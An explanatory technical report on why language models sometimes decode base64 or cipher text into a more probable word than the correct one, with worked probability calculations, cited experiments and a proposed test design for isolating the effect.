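# Plausible-continuation errors in language models: when a likely word overrides a procedure the model knows

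## How a language model chooses words, and how base64 works

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. The method works well enough that one program can translate, answer questions and explain algorithms, but it also allows a particular kind of mistake. Suppose a user asks a model to decode the string b24gbXkgb3ds, which is in base64, a common way of writing data in letters and digits. The model explains that base64 turns every three bytes into four characters and describes the lookup table correctly, but then answers "on my own" when the string encodes "on my owl".

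The exchange is a made-up example. The answer has only one wrong letter, and it looks more sensible than the correct answer. We call this a plausible-continuation error, which is a wrong output that replaces the correct one because it is more probable in context, even though the model can state the procedure that gives the correct one.

### Tokens and their probabilities

Language models read and write text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Most models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. The algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats. A frequent English word therefore tends to end up as one token, while a rare word may stay in pieces. The same text always gives the same tokens. The model receives each token as a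 unit, so it has to have learned the spelling inside it.

The model assigns each token in its vocabulary a conditional probability, which is the probability of that token given the tokens before it. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and an illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The program picks a token, adds it to the context and computes new probabilities. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

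The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

So the probability that "all the" follows that opening is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For the base64 request, the context at the first step contains the user's instruction and the encoded string. By the time the model reaches the last word, the context also contains "on my". The encoded string is just part of the context, and it affects the answer only as far as it shifts the probabilities of the next token.

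A model answers a question the same way. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a probable next token, and after "Charles", "Darwin" is probable too. The training text contained many questions followed by their answers. However, the calculation doesn't test whether an answer is true, so high probability means "typical, not correct", as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) puts it.

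### Turning probabilities into text

After a model assigns probabilities to tokens, a rule has to pick one. Researchers call this step "decoding", which is confusing when the task is also to decode something. In this report, a "decoding procedure" is the rule that turns a model's token probabilities into output text, and "base64 decoding" means turning a base64 string back into text.

Greedy decoding, the simplest decoding procedure, takes the most probable token at every step. It is deterministic, so the same model with the same context gives the same string each time. It can miss the most probable sequence because it chooses each token by its probability at that step alone. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, but the most probable continuation after A has probability 0.5 and the most probable one after B has 0.9. Greedy decoding takes A and produces a sequence with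 probability 0.30, even though the sequence through B has probability 0.36.

Jurafsky and Martin report that practitioners mostly avoid greedy decoding because it produces generic, repetitive prose. That drawback matters in an essay, but it matters little when a model is decoding base64, since there is only one right answer.

The usual alternative is sampling, in which the program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A token with probability 0.44 comes up 44 times in 100. Plain sampling has its own trouble: each odd token is rare, but there are so many of them that one turns up fairly often. Temperature is the common adjustment. The network first produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With a temperature τ, the program divides every score u by τ before the conversion:

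P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

A temperature below 1 makes the gaps between scores larger and moves probability towards the front-runner. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. Jurafsky and Martin work this out for a toy vocabulary of four words with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
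| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

As τ approaches 0, the procedure becomes greedy decoding. The four words keep the same order in every row because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking. Temperature therefore changes how often the most likely token is chosen, but not which token that is.

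### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities come from training, most of which is pretraining. In pretraining, the model processes billions of tokens of text, largely from the web, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average penalty. The penalty is calculated the same way whatever the reason a token came next, whether the text is "own" after "on my" or a decoded message after a base64 string.

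Jurafsky and Martin list three later stages of training, which change how the model responds to a request. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with suitable responses, still by predicting tokens. In preference alignment, it sees pairs of responses in which a person or another model has chosen one and rejected the other, and it is trained to favour the chosen one. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses multi-step problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics or logic puzzles. Base64 decoding would suit that stage, since a few lines of code can check any answer.

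Language models can learn base64 without being taught it separately. The blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* shows ChatGPT and Gemini answering base64-encoded questions, such as "What is 2 + 3?", without further instruction. The post argues that models learn the rule because the web contains a great deal of base64 and many tutorials on it, and because learning the rule is easier than memorising every instance. It wrongly describes these models' pretraining as filling in masked words, but the argument applies equally well to next-token prediction. The demonstrations are weak evidence that the models carry out the rule exactly, though. The post's other test question, "What is the capital of Finland?", is so predictable that a model could pass by reading some of the characters and guessing the rest.

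### Base64 by hand

Computers store text as bytes, groups of eight bits. Base64 lets arbitrary bytes pass through some older systems that accept only a limited set of printable characters. Josefsson (2006) sets out the standard procedure in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*. An encoder takes three bytes, or 24 bits, and splits them into four groups of six. It reads each group as a number from 0 to 63 and looks that number up in a table of 64 characters, where A to Z stand for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits 0 to 9 for 52 to 61, and the signs + and / for 62 and 63.

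For "owl", the three bytes are the standard character codes of the letters: 111 for o, 119 for w and 108 for l. In binary these are 01101111, 01110111 and 01101100. Written end to end and cut into sixes, they give:

| Six bits | 011011 | 110111 | 011101 | 101100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 27 | 55 | 29 | 44 |
| Character | b | 3 | d | s |

So "owl" becomes b3ds. For "own", only the last byte changes, to 01101110 (110, the code for n). The first three groups stay the same and the fourth becomes 101110, which is 46, or u, so "own" becomes b3du.

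The rest of the phrase works the same way. The word "on" and the space after it become b24g, and "my" and its space become bXkg. The full string is b24gbXkgb3ds for "on my owl" and b24gbXkgb3du for the common phrase "on my own". Only the last of the twelve characters differs. The codes for l and n are 108 and 110, which differ by one bit, so the two phrases differ in only one of their 72 bits.

Base64 decoding reverses the encoding steps. The decoder looks up each character's number, writes it as six bits, joins all the bits and splits them into groups of eight. Because the code uses groups of six, it splits each letter's bits between two characters. In b3ds, the code for "owl", the l takes its first two bits from the d and the other six from the s, so the s does not stand for l by itself. Changing the d to a c gives b3cs, which decodes to "ow" followed by a comma. A model therefore cannot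 decode base64 with a fixed list of which character stands for which letter, as it could with a simple substitution cipher.

A fixed list of words would not do either. The cuts fall every three bytes from the start of the text, so the code for a word depends on how many bytes come before it. InQuest's *Base64 Encoded Regular Expressions for Fun and Profit* states the rule: the encoding of a byte depends on its position modulo 3, that is, on the remainder after dividing its position by three. The same pair of words at each of the three possible offsets looks like this:

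| Bytes before the word | Text with "owl" | Base64 | Base64 with "own" instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "owl" | b3ds | b3du |
| 1 | " owl" | IG93bA== | IG93bg== |
| 2 | "a owl" | YSBvd2w= | YSBvd24= |

The equals signs are padding. If the text ends partway through a three-byte group, the encoder fills out the last six-bit group with zeros and adds one or two equals signs to make the output a multiple of four characters long. The three codes for "owl" look almost entirely different from each other, but in each row the codes for "owl" and "own" differ by only one character. Security tools have to account for these different encodings of the same text. For example, YARA, a program that searches files for given patterns, looks for three different strings when a user asks it to find one phrase in base64.

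Someone decoding base64 by hand would first divide the string into groups of four characters. A language model receives the string as tokens, which have different boundaries. *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a port of OpenAI's tokenizer, contains the rules that several model families use to split text before byte-pair encoding. All of these rules split between letters and digits. GPT-4o's rule also splits where a capital follows a lower-case letter, so it divides b24gbXkgb3ds into b, 24, gb, Xkgb, 3 and ds. The base64 groups are b24g, bXkg and b3ds. The first boundary between these groups falls inside "gb", and the second inside "Xkgb". Llama 3's rule keeps "gbXkgb" in one piece, with both boundaries inside it. Byte-pair encoding may leave a piece as several tokens, but it never joins two pieces, so b3ds cannot reach either model as one token. The other string ends in "du" instead of "ds", and the model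 can distinguish the two phrases only by that difference.

Suppose that a model has read the string, has written "on my", and gives "own" a probability of 0.6 and "owl", the right word, 0.4. These numbers are invented and leave out every other token. Greedy decoding writes "own" every time. Sampling at temperature 1 writes "owl" four times in ten, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces that to about three in ten. If the two probabilities are swapped, greedy decoding is always right, while sampling at temperature 1 still writes "own" four times in ten, and lowering the temperature makes that error less frequent. A user who sees one wrong answer therefore can't tell whether the fault lies in the probabilities, which training sets, or in the decoding procedure, and the remedies differ.

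## Why the likely word beats the decoded word

The probabilities of 0.6 for "own" and 0.4 for "owl" were invented, but two plausible assumptions lead to nearly the same numbers: "own" is far more common than "owl" after "on my", and the model reads base64 characters well but not perfectly. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) connects these assumptions by arguing that a system trained to predict internet text will lean towards probable text even in tasks where probability has no bearing on the answer.

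### The prior and the evidence

McCoy and colleagues describe the model's task as finding the output that maximises P(output | input), the probability of the output given the input. Here the input is the request with its encoded string, and the outputs are the messages that the model could write. Bayes' rule, a standard result of probability theory, rewrites the quantity:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

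P(input) is the same for every candidate output, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The best output maximises P(input | output) × P(output).

The prior, P(output), is how probable the output is given only the surrounding words. The likelihood, P(input | output), is how probable the encoded string would be if that output were correct. The evidence is the ratio of two outputs' likelihoods, which measures how strongly the string, as the model reads it, favours one output over the other.

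In base64 decoding, the likelihood alone should determine the answer. The lowercase text "on my owl" has one standard encoding, b24gbXkgb3ds, and no other text shares it. The likelihood of that string is therefore 1 given "on my owl" and 0 given any other text, and multiplying even a large prior by 0 gives 0. But McCoy and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to have learned these likelihoods exactly. If it treats b24gbXkgb3ds as even slightly possible given "on my own", a large enough prior for that phrase can make up for the small likelihood.

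They claim only that the problem has this form, so a system that solves it approximately should behave as if it weighed both a likelihood and a prior. They leave open whether a language model actually computes these two quantities or arrives at its probabilities in some quite different way. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) defend this use of Bayesian models, which cognitive scientists have long applied to people. They argue that a Bayesian model can help to explain a system that is only roughly Bayesian, and that the places where the system departs from the model show what needs another explanation.

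Language models can depart widely from Bayesian inference. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compared models with an exact Bayesian calculation on a task that involved working out a rule from examples. Only 2.8% of the models' errors matched the answer the calculation rated most probable, while 41% were exact copies of an output from the examples. A model decoding base64 already knows the rule, so this result isn't direct evidence against the account of "owl" and "own", but it is a reason not to attribute every wrong answer to the prior.

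The account also predicts that the prior should matter most when the likelihoods are least exact. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, name two such cases, when the task is rare in the training text and when the input is rare there. They tested both predictions on several tasks, including ciphers. Base64 is common, but the encoded form of a common phrase probably appears more often than that of an odd one. "Owl" may therefore have both a lower prior and a less familiar encoding.

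### The calculation for "owl" and "own"

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose the model has written "on my" and the next word can only be "own" or "owl". In ordinary text, "own" is 10,000 times more likely than "owl" here. Suppose also that the model reads a base64 character correctly 99% of the time, and that its errors are spread evenly over the other 63 characters. "Reading" here means whatever the network does to take in the string.

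The two encodings differ only in the last character, which is s for "owl" and u for "own". Suppose the model reads an s. If the message is "owl", the probability of reading an s is 0.99. If the message is "own", the model has misread a u as an s, which has a probability of 0.01/63, or about 0.00016. The ratio of these probabilities favours "owl" by 6,237 to 1, but the prior favours "own" by 10,000 to 1. "Own" is therefore about 1.6 times as likely as "owl", or 62% against 38%.

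Better reading changes the result quickly:

| Characters read correctly | Evidence for "owl" | Probability of "own" | Probability of "owl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6,237 to 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 99.9% | 62,937 to 1 | 14% | 86% |
| 99.99% | 629,937 to 1 | 2% | 98% |

The two words are equally likely at a reliability of about 99.4%. With greedy decoding, a model that has read this string correctly will always write "own" if its reliability is just below that figure and "owl" if it is just above. Sampling at temperature 1 makes the change gradual, and a model with 99.9% reliability still writes "own" about one time in seven.

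The assumption that errors spread evenly favors the decoded word. If one in ten misreadings of u came out as s, the evidence at 99.9% reliability would be only 9,990 to 1, and the two words would be almost equally likely.

The prior depends on the context too. If the user mentions that the message is about a pet bird, "own" might be only 100 times likelier than "owl". The same 6,237 to 1 then gives "owl" a 98% probability, even though the model reads the message no better. A developer can also try to change the prior by training, or subtract it when the program chooses the output.

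The calculation suggests that a word that wrongly replaces another should be more common than the right word and have nearly the same encoding, as "own" does. The base64 encodings of "hat" (aGF0) and "own" (b3du) differ in all four characters. If the model misreads each character independently, the evidence favors "hat" over "own" by 6,237⁴ to 1, or about 1.5 quadrillion to 1, which no realistic prior could overcome.

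### What the prior is good for

Suppose a million encoded messages end in "on my own" or "on my owl", in the proportions of ordinary text. About 100 of them end in "owl". A model that reads characters with 99% reliability and follows the prior writes "own" every time, so it gets those 100 wrong. Another model with the same reliability ignores the prior and writes "owl" when the last character looks like an s and "own" otherwise. It misreads u as s in about 159 of the "own" messages and misses one "owl", so it makes about 160 errors.

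A model that follows the prior therefore errs about 1.0 time in 10,000, and one that ignores it errs about 1.6 times. The first is better for someone who cares only about total errors, but it gets the word wrong for every user whose message contains "owl", while the second gets it right in 99 of the 100 cases.

Engineers have used this trade-off deliberately for decades. Researchers at IBM and AT&T Bell Labs proposed correcting spelling with the same product of two probabilities around 1990, according to the slides for Stanford's *Introduction to Information Retrieval*. O'Reilly's *Spelling Correction* gives the example of someone who types "thew". The writer may have meant "threw" or "thew", an obscure word for muscle. The program multiplies the probability of each candidate word by the probability that a person who meant it would type "thew". It will sometimes change "thew" to "threw" when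 the writer meant muscle, but most writers are better off.

Correcting a typing error differs from decoding base64 because the error happens before the program sees the text, so the program has to guess what the writer meant. An intact base64 string contains no such error, and the only noise is in the model's own reading of it. The prior can still help the model recover from a misreading.

Reading a smudged word is a closer comparison. Someone who sees "on my ow" followed by a smudge will sensibly read "own". *DECKER* (2026), which describes a way to recover typed text from noisy signals, measured how much such guesses help. The system alone recovered 42.6% of sentences exactly, and adding GPT-4 to correct its output raised that to 72.8%. On random strings, language models added no more than 2 to 3 percentage points, because random text has no patterns from which to predict the missing characters.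 *LLM-Assisted LDPC Decoding via Syndrome-Verified Semantic Priors* (2026) uses a language model to repair characters damaged in transmission, but the receiver checks each suggestion before using it.

People also seem to combine the two factors when they read. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) models sentence comprehension as a prior multiplied by a likelihood. Comparative illusions are sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine until the reader tries to say what they mean.

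Models can misread a word that is legible but odd. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) altered letters inside words and tested whether text-reading systems would restore the original word instead of copying what was in the image. Traditional character-recognition programs restored none of the altered words, while most vision-language models (language models that also accept images) restored a substantial fraction. The paper attributes the difference to the strength of the language prior. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), a model called DeepSeek-OCR correctly unscrambled "ayreadl" as "already", but it read "eepetadr", a scramble of "repeated", as "expected".

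*LinguDistill* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. It describes an attempt to restore the language ability of a small vision-language model. The resulting model failed on 11 of 50 nonsense strings and turned "PEAEC" into "peace". A comparison model with a weaker prior failed on 4. The numbers are small, but the difference is in the direction the calculation predicts.

*State-Conditioned Visual Evidence Retrieval for Fine-Grained Perception in Document Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that it is an open question whether a system that reads printed text should correct misspellings or reproduce them. A historian might want them reproduced, while someone tidying up an invoice might want them corrected. A request to decode base64 doesn't leave that choice open, because it asks for the text that the string encodes.

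An explicit request doesn't always overcome the prior, even when the task is only to copy. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a test in which models had to repeat an odd sentence exactly. Small models usually managed it, while larger ones failed more often, possibly because they had a stronger prior for grammatical sentences. That result is now old, and all the models tested in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) did better on the same task when they had more room to reason before answering.

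### Whether the model knew the answer

A model can have the rule for base64 and still be uncertain about the result of applying it to one string. The model in the calculation has the rule and reads the last character as s, but it can't rule out a misreading, so it gives "owl" a probability of 38%. Because of that uncertainty, a wrong answer here doesn't mean that the model had the right answer and wrote a more likely one anyway. Ku and colleagues draw on the distinction in cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, the observed behaviour. A wrong answer is a failure of performance and need not mean that the ability is missing.

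*Base64Bench*, from October 2025, tested how reliably models could encode and decode base64 without tools or written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best overall, got 75.9% of all items exactly right. Its score rose to 91.6% when answers needed only 95% similarity to the correct one, so many of its errors were small.

The same model decoded strings of about 130 random characters perfectly 58% of the time. Such a string takes about 174 base64 characters, so if errors are independent, the model read each one correctly about 99.7% of the time (0.58 to the power 1/174). With that figure, the owl calculation gives "owl" a probability of about 67%. This rough estimate puts a good model of 2025 close to the point where the prior and the evidence balance, though errors may cluster and newer models may read more accurately.

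A comment under the *Base64Bench* post describes a case in which a user gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a long, damaged base64 string. Decoding the relevant parts by hand gives "obit", "nerfe" and "patherns", but the model wrote "orbit", "nerve" and "patterns". This is what one would expect if the model's prior for likely words had overridden the decoding.

The case is ambiguous, however, because the text was full of mistakes and the model may have corrected some of them on purpose. It also kept the word "Wab" and noted that it should probably be "Web", so it could report an unlikely word when it read one.

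The simple calculation also doesn't explain "orbit" well. "Orbit" is one letter longer than "obit", so it shifts every later letter and changes the encoding of the rest of the passage. That should be overwhelming evidence against "orbit", yet the model wrote it and still read the rest correctly. Perhaps it matched pieces of the string to words without keeping an exact count of the bytes, although one example can't establish that.

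### Whether the model is just doing its job

Someone might object that this is not an error, because developers train language models to predict probable text and "own" is the probable word.

The objection is wrong because the prior is only part of the prediction. The model has to predict the next word from the whole context, including the encoded string. When the model is asked to decode b24gbXkgb3ds, the word after "on my" in a correct decoding is always "owl", so an ideal predictor of correct decodings would give "owl" a probability of 1. "Own" is the better guess only for a predictor that is uncertain what the string decodes to.

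*GPTs are predictors not imitators* makes the general point with a harder example. The internet may contain lists of hashes, which are scrambled codes computed from pieces of text, next to the text that produced them. Predicting the text from its hash would mean breaking the code, however ordinary the text looked. Base64 strings paired with their decodings are similar, but anyone can reverse the encoding, and learning the rule improves the prediction.

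*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar explanation. A model that exactly matched an error-free training distribution would make no errors, and real models make them because they only approximate that distribution. Web text contains some wrong decodings, and a perfect predictor of the web would give them some probability. That is a reason to specify correct decodings, but it doesn't explain why "own" should beat "owl" in general.

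The objection is right that training gives the model little reason to improve on this particular word. In the example, ordinary messages rarely end in "owl". For a model with 99% reliability, uncertainty about the last word adds less than 0.0002 to the loss on average, on a scale where a token predicted with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7. A reply to *GPTs are predictors not imitators* stresses that real predictors have limited resources and must use them where they reduce prediction error most. Reading the last character perfectly would hardly reduce that error here.

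Random data would put more pressure on the model to read accurately. With 64 equally likely characters, the same 99% reliability adds about 0.1 to the loss for each character, roughly 500 times as much as the uncertainty between "own" and "owl" adds, because no prior can compensate for a misreading.

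## Testing whether probability caused an error

When a model decodes the base64 string for "on my owl" as "on my own", the higher probability of "own" is only one possible cause. The model may be unable to decode base64, or it may have misread one character by chance. Its tokens may divide the string awkwardly, or the string may already have contained an error. Any of these could produce the same wrong letter, so a single answer can't show which one did. To test whether probability caused the error, a tester needs many answers to inputs that differ only in how probable the correct answer is.

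### Building the test

The phrases "on my own" and "on my owl" make a suitable pair. They have the same number of letters, and their base64 strings differ only in the last character. If a model decodes "own" correctly but also writes "own" when the string encodes "owl", the prior is a plausible cause. However, the model might simply tend to take a final s for a u. To separate these two explanations, the tester can add a context in which "owl" is the likely word. These four inputs are constructed:

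| Text | Base64 | Last word in this context |
|---|---|---|
| on my own | b24gbXkgb3du | likely |
| on my owl | b24gbXkgb3ds | unlikely |
| tawny owl | dGF3bnkgb3ds | likely |
| tawny own | dGF3bnkgb3du | unlikely |

If the prior causes the errors, the model will decode "on my owl" as "on my own" and "tawny own" as "tawny owl". If the model instead misreads the cipher letter s, which stands for l, as u, which stands for n, it will get "on my owl" and "tawny owl" wrong but "on my own" and "tawny own" right.

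The words in a base64 pair should have the same length, because one extra letter changes most of the string after it. The tester should also run both strings through the model's tokenizer and keep only pairs with equal token counts. GPT-4o's splitting rule leaves "ds" or "du" at the end of all four strings above, so these pairs are well matched at the end, which is the part that matters.

Each answer is then classed as correct, regularised or other. A regularised answer replaces an unlikely correct word with a similar, more likely one, such as "own" for "owl". An accuracy score would count both "own" and "owx" as errors, but only "own" suggests that word probability caused the error. If a slip replaced the l in "owl" with a different letter at random, it would produce "own" one time in 25. About two of 50 wrong answers would then be "own" by chance, so a count of 30 would need another explanation.

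Random letters of the same length serve as a control, because they contain no familiar word for the model to fall back on. Together, the three kinds of input give patterns like these:

| Likely wording | Unlikely wording | Random letters | Most plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Often regularised | Mostly right | The model reads well, but a strong prior sometimes outweighs its reading |
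| Mostly right | Often regularised | Mostly wrong | The model reads poorly, and the prior hides this on ordinary text |
| Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong, few regularised | Mostly wrong | The model can't carry out the procedure on these inputs |
| A few errors | About as many, few regularised | About as many | Random slips |

Even random letters don't remove the prior completely, since a model also assigns higher probability to some letter sequences than to others. In an example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, the text-reading model DeepSeek-OCR turned the random letters "qUtjpy" into "u'qtippy", which is easier to pronounce than the original, though it isn't a word.

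### The rot-13 experiments

The best measurements of this kind come from McCoy and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 at a temperature of 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. Their main task was rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. It is simpler than base64 because each letter always has the same replacement, so "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja".

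The researchers prepared three sets of 100 sentences. The high-probability set came from recent articles on the news site Global Voices. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to score how surprising each word was, and chose sentences without any very surprising word. For the medium-probability set, they used another model, RoBERTa, to replace words with less likely ones that still fitted the grammar. Each replacement had the same number of letters as the original, and each sentence kept the same number of tokens. For the low-probability set, they shuffled all the words of the medium-probability sentences except the first and last.

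One sentence went through these stages as follows:

| Set | Sentence |
|---|---|
| High probability | Are they now building a bridge of their own? |
| Medium probability | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? |
| Low probability | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? |

Someone decoding rot-13 letter by letter would find all three sets equally easy. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences correctly and 13% of the low-probability ones. With 100 sentences in each set, the standard errors are about 5 and 3 percentage points, so chance alone would very rarely produce a 38-point gap.

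McCoy and colleagues also checked that the encoded sentences were about equally probable in all three sets. They then fitted a regression that controlled for length, token counts and the probability of the input. The probability of the correct answer as ordinary text still had a clear effect on both models (p < 0.0001).

Other tasks with a fixed procedure gave similar results. GPT-4's accuracy was:

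| Task | Likely output | Unlikely output |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin back into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

Word reversal is useful evidence because the model doesn't have to decode any letters and only has to reorder the words it is given. The article-swapping result is harder to interpret because a sentence with an odd output also has an odd input. McCoy and colleagues tried four versions of that task to separate the effects of input and output, and concluded that the output mattered more.

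Shuffled sentences show that probability affects accuracy, but they don't show which wrong answer the model tends to give. To test this, the researchers took the 100 high-probability sentences and changed one word in each by hand to a grammatical but unlikely word, at most two single-letter edits away from the original. If the prior caused the errors, the models should tend to write the original word instead of the new one.

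Both models gave the regularised answer more often than the correct one, whether the scoring covered the full sentence or only the changed word. When GPT-4 decoded the rot-13 for "their names were chanted for security reasons", it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". It also turned "otters" into "others" and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". In "a bridge of their owl", it replaced "owl" with "own", the same substitution as in the made-up base64 example.

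Some errors fit the probability explanation less well. GPT-4 once turned "independent" into "impending" and "Indonesia" into "Indianapolis" in the same sentence. The wrong words resemble the right ones, but "the impending filmmaking scene in Indianapolis" is not a more natural phrase than the original. A tester should not count these as probability errors, even though the wrong words are real words.

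The errors became much larger when the cipher was less familiar. GPT-4's answers averaged 3.4 single-character edits from the correct sentence with rot-13 and 68.4 with rot-10, which works the same way but is rarer on the web. Some of the rot-10 answers were famous lines with almost no connection to the input, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. These answers are very probable as text, but a scoring rule that checks only for a similar likely word would miss them, so it helps to record the edit distance as well.

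The instructions can also change which words are likely. When GPT-4 decoded a rot-2 message that read "This decision was influenced by the political climate", it answered "This decryption was engineered by the programming language". "Decryption" is rarer than "decision" in ordinary text, so its general frequency can't explain the error. The prompt was about a cipher, which made related words more likely. Both members of a pair should therefore have the same instructions, and an estimate of the prior should include those instructions in the context.

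McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks and examples are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do them. They used simple prompts for most of the work, knowing that other prompts could raise accuracy, because a fair comparison requires only that both conditions use the same prompt. Their percentages describe two models from 2023. A newer model may decode all of these sentences correctly. The tester would then need harder inputs to find out whether the same preference remains.

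### Why ordinary sentences can hide poor decoding

Testing base64 decoding by encoding many ordinary sentences and counting the correct answers can miss errors caused by probability, because improbable sentences are rare in ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues make this point about rot-13. In the earlier calculation, the model that followed the prior got every "owl" wrong but made only about one error in 10,000 messages. A test with 1,000 such messages would have about a 90% chance of finding no error.

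Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, measured how much ordinary words help. They gave GPT-4o text in Caesar ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places, and compared English with random nonsense words:

| Shift | English decoded correctly | Nonsense decoded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

GPT-4o did well on English at a shift of 3, but that result alone doesn't show that it had mastered the cipher. Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorised the encoded forms of common words. Another possible explanation is a preference for likely text. Comparing English with nonsense words can't separate the two explanations, because nonsense words are both unlikely as answers and unfamiliar in code. They may also take more tokens. It would help to count how often the model replaces the correct word with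 a likelier one, since memorisation alone wouldn't explain writing "own" for the code of "owl".

*Base64Bench* gives the most detailed accuracy figures for base64. Its dataset has 50 samples of each of 34 kinds of text, ranging from common words to web addresses, keys and random strings. Each model had to encode and decode every sample, for a total of 3,400 items. The author scored each answer by the number of single-character edits needed to turn it into the target, scaled by length so that a perfect match got 1. For encoding tasks, the scoring program first decoded the model's base64 string and gave 0 if decoding failed.

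When only exact answers counted, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 73.7% and GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, at 65.8%. These figures combine encoding and decoding, and most models were better at decoding. Several strong Claude models are missing because they refused too many items or safety filters blocked their answers. Anyone repeating such a test should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

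The results on random strings suggest that the larger models had learned something general about base64. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58% of the strings of about 130 random characters and perfectly encoded 42% of them. It couldn't have memorised those strings, and knowing which text is likely helps little when the characters are random. It was the only model to decode any random strings of about 800 characters or more, and it recovered one complete private key. Smaller models could handle some common words and technical text but struggled with random strings.

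*Base64Bench* can't show how much of the difference between common words and random strings is due to probability. The common words were short, while many of the random strings were long and so gave more opportunities for error. The post also doesn't distinguish substitutions of a more likely string from other mistakes. Adding test items in which an unlikely word replaces a likely one of the same length, such as "owl" for "own", would test the effect of probability.

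Newer models are much more accurate on at least some base64 texts. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model recovered 86, 87 and 87 of 87 messages respectively. When a model is nearly always right, it makes too few errors to classify, so a tester has to use longer strings or less likely words. Researchers should also run the paired test on base64 itself, since there appears to be no controlled study of word substitution in base64.

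A tester can quickly make the decoded text look unfamiliar by applying a second cipher before the base64 encoding. For example, rot-13 turns "on my owl" into "ba zl bjy", and base64 turns that into YmEgemwgYmp5. The tester asks the model to decode the base64 string and not to decode the result any further. The correct answer, "ba zl bjy", looks like nonsense, so knowing which English words are likely gives little help. If a model decodes b24gbXkgb3ds correctly but fails on YmEgemwgYmp5, its success with the English phrase may have depended partly on its prior for English text.

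This control is imperfect because rot-13 also appears on the web. A model's training data may contain "bja", the code for "own", more often than "bjy", and the model may decode the inner cipher without being asked. Random letters avoid both problems. Another method is to add noise to the text before encrypting it. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) did this to some of its sentences, partly to make models rely less on the surrounding meaning.

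### Ruling out other causes

An error counts as a plausible-continuation error only if the model can state the procedure. A tester can ask for the base64 rule in a separate conversation, so that the explanation doesn't change how the model answers the test item. A general description is weak evidence because the model may have memorised a tutorial. Correct answers about details the task uses, such as the number that base64 assigns to the character s or its six-bit form, are better evidence.

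Musawi and Lu ran a similar test with the Caesar cipher. In one version, the models had to write a table of letter replacements along with the answer. Every valid table GPT-4o wrote was correct. But at a shift of 3, it got 80% of the English texts right and only 6% of the nonsense texts, with encoding and decoding combined. Since the model wrote the correct replacements, not knowing the rule can't explain those failures.

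A tokenization problem is harder to exclude, because the model might be unable to spell the words its tokens represent. McCoy and colleagues tested this by asking their models to spell 1,000 words that were single tokens. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% correctly and GPT-4 99.9%. For base64, the tester should also ask the model to list the characters of the encoded string one by one. If the model omits or changes any, the error is in reading the string, although the prior may still influence the final word.

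Another useful check is to ask the model for an exact copy of the plain phrase "on my owl", and then of the encoded string. If the model copies both correctly but still decodes the string as "on my own", the error arises somewhere in the conversion from string to phrase. The correct copies show that the model can write the odd word and reproduce the string.

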